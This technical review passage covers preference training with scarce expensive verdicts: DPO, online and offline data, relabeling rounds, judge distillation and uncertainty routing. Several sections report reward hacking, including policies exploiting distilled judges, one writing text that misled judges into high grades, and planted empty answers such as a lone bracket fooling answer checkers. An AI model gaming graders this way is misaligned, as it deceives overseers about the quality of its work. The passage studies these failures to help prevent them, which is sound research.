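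The loss allows the bad outcome but doesn't force it. If each response had its own adjustable score, a training step would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. C's probability could still rise for a while. If the policy began with A at 10%, B at 80% and C at 10%, C would be at 15% by the time A caught up with B. In a language model the responses also share parameters, so a step that makes B less likely can make a similarly worded A less likely too, and the lost probability has to go to other responses. Lambert describes the fall in both responses' probabilities, with the rejected one's falling further, as one of DPO's core problems. How much harm it does in practice is not well understood.

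### What can be over-optimized without a scorer

DPO never queries a scorer, but the policy's implied reward acts as one, and training fits it to a limited number of verdicts. The loss, −log σ(m), keeps falling as m grows, so the fit has no natural stopping point. To predict a verdict with 99% confidence at λ = 0.1, the policy must multiply the starting model's odds of the winner against the loser by 99^10, or about 10^20. Long training on the same pairs can therefore move the policy very far from the starting model, even though the derivation began with a penalty for moving away from it.

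Training also picks up any accidental feature that winners share, such as length. If the check is a language model, its biases become part of the data. Lambert notes that GPT-4 is known to favor long answers and answers like its own, so the winners in data it labeled are somewhat more likely to come from an OpenAI model or one with a similar style.

Reward hacking is a smaller danger here than in reinforcement learning, because the policy generates no responses during training and so cannot find a hack by trial and error and have it reinforced. It can only exaggerate features that already distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, or drift toward responses that nobody has judged.

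### Online and offline training at equal KL divergence

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made an early controlled comparison of training on stored pairs (offline) and on pairs the policy writes as it learns (online). As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a large model stood in for the expensive check. Here it was a preference model with 11 billion parameters, used to relabel four public datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policies trained directly on those labels. For the online policies, the researchers first trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, then used it to label new pairs throughout training. Both methods therefore used the same expensive labels. They also used the same loss, a relative of DPO's that pulls the gap between the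 two log ratios toward a fixed target.

With both online and offline training, the policy's win rate against a strong fixed opponent rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally did better. Their peak win rates were higher on all four tasks, with the widest gaps on summarization and helpfulness. If anything, the comparison favored offline training, since Tang and colleagues tried many settings for it and only one for online training.

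They then tested several explanations for the gap. If online training does better because its pairs are more varied, an offline policy trained on the same pairs should catch up. The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them. This helped little except on the chat task. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling lowered performance at a given KL divergence. This suggests that a verdict is still useful if it comes somewhat late, but much less useful if the response comes from a very different stage of training.

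Better responses did not close the gap either. Offline training on pairs in which the final online policy wrote both responses improved only slightly on the starting model, although the responses were far better. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. A developer collecting verdicts in advance should therefore be cautious about using them all on the best responses available, because the policy being trained may be unlikely to write anything like them.

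Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of progress on stored pairs, was also a poor guide to how well a policy wrote. Offline policies learned to rank 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly. The probability of the winning responses fell in every run where the researchers tracked it, most steeply in the offline ones. Increasing the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training but did not close it.

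### Weak regularization and a proposed fix

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, blame the KL penalty, which they argue weakens as an offline policy moves. Let ρ be the difference between the two log ratios, so that m = λρ. While ρ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − λρ/2 + λ²ρ²/8

The middle term rewards agreement with the verdict, and the last term penalizes movement away from the starting model. If the current policy writes the pairs, the average gradient of the last term matches that of a KL penalty, up to a constant factor. If the starting model wrote them, the match holds only while the two models are close. Once they diverge, the last term restrains the policy only on responses the starting model tends to write, and training can lower the probability of the winner and the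 loser together. That probability then moves to responses outside the data, like C in the example.

Their fix is to multiply each pair's loss by the weight

[π(w)/π₀(w)] × [π(l)/π₀(l)]

This is importance sampling, which reweights old data to resemble what the current policy would write. In the three-response example, the pair's weight is 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 at the good outcome and 0.2 × 0.022 = 0.004 at the bad one. As the policy drifts toward C, the pair loses nearly all its influence on training. A cap on the weight keeps a few pairs from dominating.

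Nguyen and colleagues tested this on summarization with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.01), most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. The reweighted version did not decline and settled at a KL divergence of about 30. On a dataset of assistant conversations, GPT-4 preferred the reweighted version's answers to the dataset's winning answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, the reweighted version scored 6.3%, DPO scored 5.8%, and the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues scored 6.9%.

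The gains are modest, and the researchers note that the method works much like early stopping. It can keep the policy from producing responses that nobody has judged, but only running the check again can show whether those responses are good.

### Relabeling in rounds

A developer can return to the check a few times during training. The current policy writes a batch of responses, the check labels them, the policy trains on them for a while, and the cycle repeats. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Answer matching supplied the verdicts in mathematics, and a reward model of the same size supplied them in chat. Math500 is a set of mathematics problems, and Arena-Hard is a chat benchmark similar to AlpacaEval:

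| Refresh interval | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, untrained | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| 100 steps | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| 5 steps | not run | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| 1 step (online DPO) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| 1 step (GRPO) | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step, with differences within the margin of error. All the refreshed versions clearly beat offline DPO.

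Longer intervals between refreshes did more harm in chat than in mathematics. Arena-Hard scores were about seven points lower with an interval of 10 steps than with 5, although AlpacaEval showed no such loss. At 100 steps, the researchers found training too unstable to use. Stale responses may not be the only cause. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 100 steps meant about three passes over the same responses, and the settings also differed from those in mathematics. In the mathematics runs, each refresh also replaced the reference model π₀ in the loss with the current policy. When the researchers omitted this step in online DPO, response lengths collapsed and the validation reward fell.

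Longer intervals reduce the number of times training has to wait, but not the number of verdicts. At 64 problems per step, an interval of 100 steps means checking 6,400 problems at once. This works very well for a check with high latency and plenty of capacity, such as an overnight test run on many machines, but it doesn't reduce the workload of an expert with a fixed number of hours.

### Why a few rounds can beat one

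*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains the advantage of rounds through coverage, which measures how well the policy that writes the responses represents what the ideal policy would write. If the ideal policy often gives a kind of answer that the starting model gives once in 1,000 tries, the developer needs roughly 1,000 samples to see one. The paper's coverage number, C, is large when coverage is poor.

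When preference data is collected offline, every pair comes from the starting model, so poor coverage makes every verdict less informative. When it is collected in rounds, the policy moves closer to the ideal after each batch, and its next responses are more relevant. In one mathematical model, getting within a distance ε of the ideal policy offline requires on the order of C/ε² verdicts in the worst case. Collecting in rounds requires about log(R/ε) batches, each with roughly the larger of C and R²/ε² verdicts, where R limits how far the ideal policy can be from the starting model.

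Suppose C is 1,000, R is 7 and ε is 0.1. Ignoring constants and minor factors, offline training needs about 100,000 verdicts. Training in rounds needs about 4,900 in each of four or five batches, or roughly 21,000 in total. The guarantee requires a first batch large enough to overcome the starting model's poor coverage, so splitting a small supply of verdicts into many tiny rounds could lose the benefit.

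Under a further assumption about how coverage improves, the best plan has large batches at the beginning and end and smaller ones between. The early batches are large to make up for poor coverage, and the late ones are large because the remaining distinctions are fine. Kim and colleagues also describe a design that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set of responses chosen in advance to cover every relevant direction of difference. Two rounds would suit a slow check well, but choosing the fixed set requires a known list of relevant features and a separate calculation for every prompt. The theory also assumes a much simpler policy than a language model.

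Their experiments are broadly consistent with this. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 32.0% on AlpacaEval before training and 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO. With new responses in each round, it scored 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. The extra rounds also used more verdicts, here from a reward model, so the comparison does not hold the number of labels fixed.

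### When another model should write the responses

The policy's own responses are not always the best ones to label. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds each. In each round they used either the model's own responses or a fixed set written by other models, with the same preference model labeling both. These are the changes in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points:

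| Model and round | Score before the round | Own responses | Other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, round 1 | 24.6 | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr, round 1 | 8.1 | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Zephyr, round 2, after other models' responses | 20.8 | +12.5 | +3.0 |
| Phi-2, round 1 | 5.8 | −1.6 | +0.2 |

Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. Early on, a model benefits from varied responses that show which kinds the check rates highly. Later it benefits more from high-quality responses close to its own. Llama-3, already extensively trained, was in the later stage from the start, while Zephyr entered it after one round. Coverage is a similar explanation. A weak model rarely writes a good answer, so comparing two of its answers reveals little about what a good one looks like.

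Developers of open models have also disagreed about this. Lambert recounts that the Tülu 3 team, in 2024, considered it important to include some responses from the model being trained. In 2025, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 teams instead took every preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected response from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. They reasoned that the difference between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Tang and colleagues, in which a large difference between responses did not help if both were far from what the starting model would write. The models, data and tasks all differed, so neither result settles the question. Running a small pilot with each kind of pair before buying the rest of the labels is a cheap precaution.

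### How much of the gain comes from the preference model

In many iterative systems, the expensive check labels only the original response pairs. A preference model is trained on those verdicts and then labels the new responses in later rounds. These rounds add no new information from the check, yet the system often beats DPO trained on the same verdicts. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) attributes much of this gain to the preference model itself.

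Researchers compared two ways of predicting a verdict from the same data and the same underlying language model. An explicit preference model adds a small output layer that gives each response a single score. DPO's implied reward adds up log ratios for every token in the response. The explicit model came closer to the true preference probabilities and was better at picking the best and worst of several responses. The implied reward could memorize labels that the researchers had flipped at random, while the explicit model could not. This suggests DPO fits noise in the data more easily.

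Zhang and colleagues then used the explicit model to improve offline training. Each stored pair carries a target probability that blends the verdict with the model's estimate, rather than the verdict alone. The verdict counts as 100%, so if the model gives the winner a 70% chance and the two are weighted equally, the target is 85%. The gradient from that pair reaches zero when the policy's implied probability is 85%, whereas in ordinary DPO it never reaches zero.

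With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the average win rates were 63.3% for offline DPO, 68.0% for this method and 72.7% for three rounds of iterative DPO. The explicit model recovered about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO without any new responses. By average reward it recovered only about a third, so the paper's description of this method as comparable to iterative DPO is generous. The remaining gap is consistent with the earlier shuffling experiment, in which offline training still fell behind on most tasks even though an explicit model had labeled all the pairs. Using an explicit preference model and generating fresh responses both seem to matter.

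Relying on a learned preference model for later rounds is risky when the original verdicts are poor. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. When they flipped 45%, offline DPO scored 37.6%, while iterative DPO fell to 19.3% after one round and 11.3% after three. Each round trained the policy further on the preference model's mistakes.

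### Planning for a check that takes a day or a week

The refresh interval determines how long a project waits. This table shows the waiting time for a run of 1,500 steps, the length of the chat runs above, if training pauses for every batch of verdicts and the check can handle a whole batch at once:

| Schedule | Batches | Check takes a day | Check takes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts before training | 1 | 1 day | 1 week |
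| Three rounds | 3 | 3 days | 3 weeks |
| Refresh every 100 steps | 15 | 15 days | 15 weeks |
| Refresh every 10 steps | 150 | 5 months | 2.9 years |
| Refresh every step | 1,500 | 4.1 years | 29 years |

With a one-day check, refreshing every 100 steps is practical, and the mathematics results suggest that it may work as well as constant refreshing. With a one-week check, two or three rounds are more realistic, and the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that even this can work better than a single round. Tasks that resemble open-ended chat are harder to plan for, because only intervals of 10 steps or fewer worked there. All of these experiments used verdicts that a computer could produce quickly, so they simulated the staleness a slow check would cause but did not test a slow check.

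A developer can shorten the wait by training on one batch while the check labels the next, but each verdict then concerns a policy between one and two intervals old, instead of at most one. The light-shuffling result suggests that a small lag is harmless, but the lag would be large in a run with only two or three rounds.

A large share of the budget should go to the first batch. The responses in that batch should come mainly from the starting model if it already writes some good answers, and otherwise partly from stronger models. Some of the budget should also go to checking the policy's new responses at a few points during training, since neither the loss nor the accuracy on stored pairs reliably shows when quality starts to fall.

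A learned preference model can score outputs between batches of expert verdicts, provided there are enough verdicts to train it. Reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments needed about 2,000 comparisons, which would take 2,000 expert hours to collect here. A project that can collect only a few hundred pairs is probably safer training on the expert's verdicts directly, since a preference model trained on so few could do the kind of damage seen when 45% of the labels were flipped.

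## Distilling an expensive judge into a cheap reward model

A project that can afford thousands of verdicts can use them to train a reward model, which then scores every rollout. When the expensive check is itself a language model, this is distillation. The expensive judge is the teacher, and the cheaper scorer is the student. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample responses to a set of prompts from the starting policy, from other models, or from both.
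2. Run the expensive check on those responses and store its verdicts.
3. Train the student to predict the verdicts.
4. Run reinforcement learning with the student's score as the reward.

The number of judge verdicts then depends on the size of the labeled set, not on the length of the training run. Developers can also reuse the student across several runs. But the student still has to score every rollout, so each score has to take little compute.

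### Human feedback on less than 1% of the work

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), led by Paul Christiano, applied this idea to Atari games and simulated robots, where an agent can need thousands of hours of practice. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

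With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched those trained on the real reward in all eight robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons per Atari game, the agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some games and fell short in others. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a goal that is hard to write as a formula.

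Labels were cheap in these experiments. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. If each comparison took an expert an hour, the same labels would take 5,000 hours.

### Training a scorer on comparisons

The 2017 system used the Bradley–Terry model, and reward models typically still do. The student gives each response y a single score r(y). If the expensive check prefers response w to response l, the loss is

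loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

This has the same form as the DPO loss, but the scores come from a separate model instead of the policy's own probabilities.

Suppose an early version of the student gives the winner 1.2 and the loser 1.7. The difference is −0.5, so the student gives the correct verdict a probability of σ(−0.5), or 38%, and the loss is 0.97. The training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, each with a strength of 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Later in training, the winner scores 2.1 and the loser 0.1. The probability is now 88%, the loss is 0.13 and the strength is 0.12.

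The 2017 system also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of a verdict then never falls below 5%, which caps the loss from any one verdict at about 3. Without a cap, a single careless answer can have a large effect on the fit.

Only differences in score affect the loss. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the loss, so a score of 2.1 doesn't by itself mean that a response is good. GRPO can use these scores because it subtracts the group's mean, but a developer can't use them to decide whether a response is good enough to release.

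### What the student can copy

A preference between two responses carries little information, and most teachers can provide more:

| What the student copies | What the teacher supplies | What the student does on each rollout |
|---|---|---|
| A preference | The better of two responses | Outputs a score |
| A score | A grade for each response | Outputs a score |
| A rubric | Criteria for each prompt, plus grades | Reads the criteria and outputs a score |
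| The reasoning | Written thinking, plus grades | Writes out its thinking, then outputs a score |

*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines three kinds of richer information, one of which is the size of the teacher's preference. Its loss is the squared difference between the teacher's score gap and the student's. If the teacher grades two responses 6 and 5.5 and the student scores them 2.1 and 0.1, the loss is (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25, and it reaches zero when the student's gap is also 0.5. The Bradley–Terry loss would instead keep falling as the student's gap widened, even though that gap is already too large.

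They also ask the teacher to repair the worse response with as few changes as possible. One rejected answer used L[0] to get the last element of a Python list, and the repaired version only changes this to L[-1]. Such a small edit leaves few accidental differences in length or style for the student to learn from. Finally, they continue to train the student on ordinary text generation using the teacher's answers, which is meant to preserve its general knowledge of language.

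One comparison used GPT-4o as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, a student trained only on preferences scored 70.3%, while one trained with the richer signals scored 79.5%, close to GPT-4o's 82.4%. On another benchmark, the richer signals raised the student's accuracy from 13.6% to 32.2% on hard pairs but lowered it from 91.9% to 86.4% on easy ones. Even the improved student did worse than random guessing on the hard pairs, so it probably still favored misleading features.

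Richer labels take more work because the teacher has to write, edit and grade as well as choose between responses. A human expert who has already read both responses can grade them quickly, but takes longer to edit one or explain the verdict.

### Students that copied the judge's reasoning

The most detailed test of distilled judges in training is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Yixin Liu and colleagues. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, wrote out lengthy reasoning before grading each response to a general user request from 0 to 9. This produced about 164,000 labeled examples. All the responses came from other models, not from the policies that were trained later.

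The students were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning students learned to output the grade directly. Reasoning students learned to reproduce the teacher's thinking and its grade. A round of GRPO then rewarded them for grades close to the teacher's. This mainly taught them to finish their output in the right format, and malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The researchers then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these students. Each run lasted up to 1,200 steps and produced at least 1.2 million rollouts, more than seven times the number of labeled examples. The teacher graded the policies' answers to 1,000 separate test prompts but did not contribute to the reward.

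Students that reasoned used much more compute. By default, the policy trained on 32 A100 GPUs, and a reasoning student ran on another 32. A full run took about 120 hours, so running the student took about 3,840 GPU-hours, considerably more than training it did. Students that compared pairs of responses used even more compute because they had to compare every response with the others in its group, and training the policy with them took about six times as long on the same hardware.

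Every policy trained against a non-reasoning student hacked it. The student's score rose toward the maximum of 9 while the teacher's fell steeply. With larger students, the teacher's score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter student. Adding a KL penalty to runs with that student did not help at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

When policies were trained against reasoning students of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the teacher's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, and ended very high. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning student, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart, but still got worse as training continued.

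The high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read over 100 responses from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning student. The policy had stopped doing the tasks and was adding text that misled the judge about how to grade its response. The teacher's instructions already called for very low grades for manipulative responses, and the researchers tried several more changes aimed at this pattern, but the teacher still gave the responses high grades.

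The deception also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, this Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, which are far more capable models from 2025. The two Qwen policies did not do as well there. A Llama policy trained against a pairwise reasoning student used similar tactics and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard general prompts.

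### Why agreement scores are a poor guide

Before training any policies, the researchers measured how well each student agreed with the teacher on 738 responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, shown here multiplied by 100, so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Student | Agreement with teacher | Teacher's scores for the resulting policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell steeply |
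| 14B, non-reasoning, with the teacher's rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then fell steeply |
| 8B, reasoning not copied from the teacher | 85.99 | Rose, then fell steeply |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the teacher | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the teacher | 89.34 | Kept rising |

A developer choosing by agreement would pick the 14-billion-parameter student with rubrics, and the policy would hack it. The third row shows that reasoning alone does not prevent hacking. This student learned to reason through reinforcement learning on the teacher's grades, without access to the teacher's thinking. Its agreement was almost identical to that of the smaller student that copied the thinking, but policies still hacked it.

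Longer reasoning also helped. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter students on short, medium and long versions of the teacher's reasoning, and the students' responses averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens respectively. Policies trained against the short-reasoning student showed the worst hacking, and those trained against the long-reasoning student got the highest scores from the teacher. A developer who shortens the student's reasoning to save computation may therefore lose most of the benefit.

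A sample of ordinary responses can easily miss the rare ones that training finds. Suppose a student badly overrates a kind of response that makes up one in 10,000 of the test pool. A sample of 738 would have a 93% chance of containing none. If a policy wrote such responses at the same rate, a run with 1,024 rollouts per step would produce one about every ten steps, and training would reinforce it each time.

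### The student's errors and the teacher's errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, the judge's biases and random noise. Under this definition, hacking occurs when training increases the average bias. With a distilled judge, it helps to split the bias into two parts:

student's score = true quality + teacher's error + student's own error

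The teacher's score contains only the first two terms. Here are three invented responses, graded from 0 to 9:

| Response | True quality | Teacher's error | Student's own error | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Hack of the student only | 2 | 0 | +7 | 2 | 9 |
| Hack of both judges | 1 | +8 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Both hacks get a higher reward than the honest attempt. Running the teacher on a few checkpoints would expose a policy that hacks only the student, because the teacher's scores would fall, as they did with the non-reasoning students. But a policy that deceives both judges would look excellent on the same test, as happened with the reasoning students.

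More labels, a larger student and copying the teacher's reasoning can all reduce the student's own error. They don't correct the teacher's errors, because the student learns to reproduce the teacher's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Better distillation may even make training more likely to find those errors. If the easy ways to exploit the student no longer work, the remaining ways to get an undeserved high score are those that also work on the teacher. This would explain why the policies in the 2026 experiment improved slowly for hundreds of steps before their scores rose sharply.

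Human experts also have blind spots, so a reward model trained on their half-hour reviews will learn to approve outputs with flaws that reviewers tend to miss in that time.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Some flaws in a judge are harmless because the policy never produces the responses that would reveal them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a measure called exposure, which can be calculated before reinforcement learning starts:

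exposure = responses per step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. With 256 responses per step, if the policy writes one bad pattern 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is about 1.2. If the policy writes another bad pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is about 3.1. The policy is likely to exploit the second pattern first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

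The researchers tested this on mathematics problems, using judges that compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. They studied 14 kinds of empty response, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote these on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of them before training began.

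In 12 of 36 runs across seven judges, the policy learned to exploit a flaw. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the pattern that the policy wrote most often came first in only two. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. In six further runs with only two planted patterns each, exposure correctly predicted both which pattern the policy would exploit and the period in which exploitation would begin.

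A more accurate judge was not necessarily safer. Fine-tuning one judge, a small reasoning model, to check answers raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but also raised the rate at which it accepted a lone bracket from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems. GRPO gives a rewarded response a larger advantage when fewer others in its group earn a reward. In these groups of eight, the advantage is about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of responses and about 0.7 if it accepts 65%. Training therefore reinforces an accepted hack much more strongly on hard problems.

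This kind of test takes fairly little compute. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses for each combination of starting policy and problem type, about 5% of the number in a training run, and ran each judge on 471 problems for each pattern. But the test works only for patterns someone has thought to look for, and it predicts only the first one exploited. In six runs, the policy later began to exploit another pattern that the judge accepted more often. In two of the runs, when the researchers blocked the pattern that had come first, a different one took its place after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

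The evidence also comes from one small policy with planted patterns. The deception in Liu and colleagues' experiment would probably have been hard to predict this way, because it combined several tactics and took hundreds of steps to develop.

### How judges age

A student's verdicts become less reliable as the responses it grades change, even without deliberate or accidental hacking. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model to the same mathematics problem. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

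They tested three judge models with three training methods each. In all nine cases, judges trained on older models' answers were less accurate on newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training a judge on the newer answers instead improved its accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the older answers, these judges scored at most 3.3 points lower than judges trained on those answers, and sometimes scored higher.

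A developer can update a judge trained on older answers by training it further on newer ones. This worked as well as training from scratch for one of the three models, but was 0.7 points worse for another and 3.3 points worse for the third.

In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were 2.1 to 10.2 points less accurate on questions missing from their training data than on familiar questions with new answers. When labels are limited, it therefore makes sense to collect them for the prompts that the policy will train on. In the experiment with gpt-oss-120b, the students and policies used different prompts, which may have made the students easier to hack.

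Singh and colleagues studied a change from one set of models to another, not a policy in training. Training a policy against a judge should cause the judge to make more errors than such a change does, because the policy shifts toward outputs the judge overrates.

### Relabeling what the policy writes now

The main remedy for both ageing and hacking is to label fresh rollouts and retrain the student on them. The 2017 experiments showed the need for this. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so the same rally went on indefinitely.

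The full version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* avoided this by collecting human comparisons throughout training, at a declining rate. The rate roughly halved each time the length of training doubled, so steps 1,000 to 2,000 would use about as many labels as steps 2,000 to 4,000. This schedule provides a good reward model early and leaves some of the label budget for later behavior.

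For language models, relabeling usually happens in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, standing in for human raters, picked the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these choices and optimized a policy against it.

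Over-optimization decreased with each round. In the first round, the large model's scores became negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but after four rounds they stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of using the accumulated labels. Training each new reward model on the labels from every round worked best. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons was less effective but still clearly better than the first round, which had the same number of labels. This suggests that how recent the labels are and how many there are both matter. Averaging the scores of old and new reward models did no better than using the newest one alone, at least with the smallest reward models.

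The most reliable method was to go back to the original model in every round and train it against the improved reward model. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover, even though its reward model had fresh labels. Restarting takes more computation because each round repeats the policy's training, but computation is easier to buy than expert time, so restarting will often be the better choice.

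### When retraining fails

Relabeling can fail even if every new label is correct. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's current responses become the reward model's next training data, but standard training treats the reward model as fixed during each update. They show that the policy can then exploit the reward model's errors in a way that causes retraining to reinforce those errors, a failure they call alignment collapse.

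One explanation is that a reward model has limited capacity. If the policy writes mostly one kind of response, retraining fits the reward model to that kind and may make it less accurate on others. The policy can then shift toward the responses where the remaining errors are largest. In a small simulation, the policy at first approached the best possible behavior and then drifted away, even though the reward model received new, correct scores at every iteration. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one often helped considerably.

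The proposed fix adds a term to the policy's reward that accounts for the effect of each response on the next reward model. In its simplified form, the corrected score is

r(y) − γ (r(y) − q(y)) s(y)

where q(y) is the true quality, γ sets the strength of the correction, and s(y) measures how strongly the response's score depends on the reward model's parameters. Suppose γ is 0.5 and s is 1. A response with a score of 9 and a true quality of 2 gets a corrected score of 5.5. An honest response with a score and true quality of 7 keeps its 7, so it now wins.

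Calculating this formula requires the true quality of every candidate response, which is impractical with a limited label budget. The researchers therefore propose approximating it from how much the latest retraining changed the reward model's scores. If retraining lowered a response's score, the reward model had probably overrated that response and may still overrate it.

They tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, using another model of the same size to provide the true preferences. A separate judge compared answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions. Leaving out ties, the version that used the true preferences beat ordinary retraining 63.2% of the time, and the approximation won 54.6% of the time (242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties). The approximation's advantage is small. The supporting theory also assumes that the reward model has a single best fit to its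 data, which is not generally true of large neural networks.

The results of Gauthier and colleagues conflict less with those of Wolf and colleagues than they first appear to. The simulation that collapsed kept training the same policy and trained the reward model on only the 50 most recent responses, whereas the experiment that worked best restarted the policy each round and kept all the reward model's old labels. Until there is better evidence at larger scales, restarting the policy, keeping every label and using a reward model with spare capacity seem like sensible precautions.

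None of these measures corrects the teacher's errors. If gpt-oss-120b relabeled the deceptive responses from the Llama policy, it would give them high grades again, and the retrained student would learn to reward them more consistently. New labels help with such responses only if they come from a check that the policy has not learned to deceive. A second language model may not be enough, since the responses also deceived GPT-4.1. The researchers discovered the deception by reading the responses themselves.

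## Calling the expensive judge only when the reward model is uncertain

A developer can use new verdicts from the expensive judge to correct individual rewards while the policy trains, rather than to retrain the reward model. In uncertainty routing, the reward model scores every comparison between rollouts and estimates its own uncertainty. When that uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the comparison goes to the judge, whose verdict replaces the reward model's.

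*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of this method. It was motivated by a gap in accuracy between judges on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs that tests whether a judge notices small errors of content and resists attractive style. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the better response 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, picked it 78.9% of the time. However, DeepSeek-R1 took 94 minutes to judge all 11,943 pairs, while the researchers' own reward model took less than nine.

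### Why the reward model compares pairs

Adding a constant to all of an ordinary reward model's scores for a prompt changes no preference, which makes uncertainty hard to measure. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 2.1 and 0.1, and another scores them 7.1 and 5.1. Both models score the first response 2 points higher than the second, so they imply the same preference, but their scores for the first response differ by 5.

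Xu and colleagues avoid the problem with a pairwise model. It reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs the estimated difference in reward, so the constant cancels. They trained it from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 human preferences, showing it each pair in both orders.

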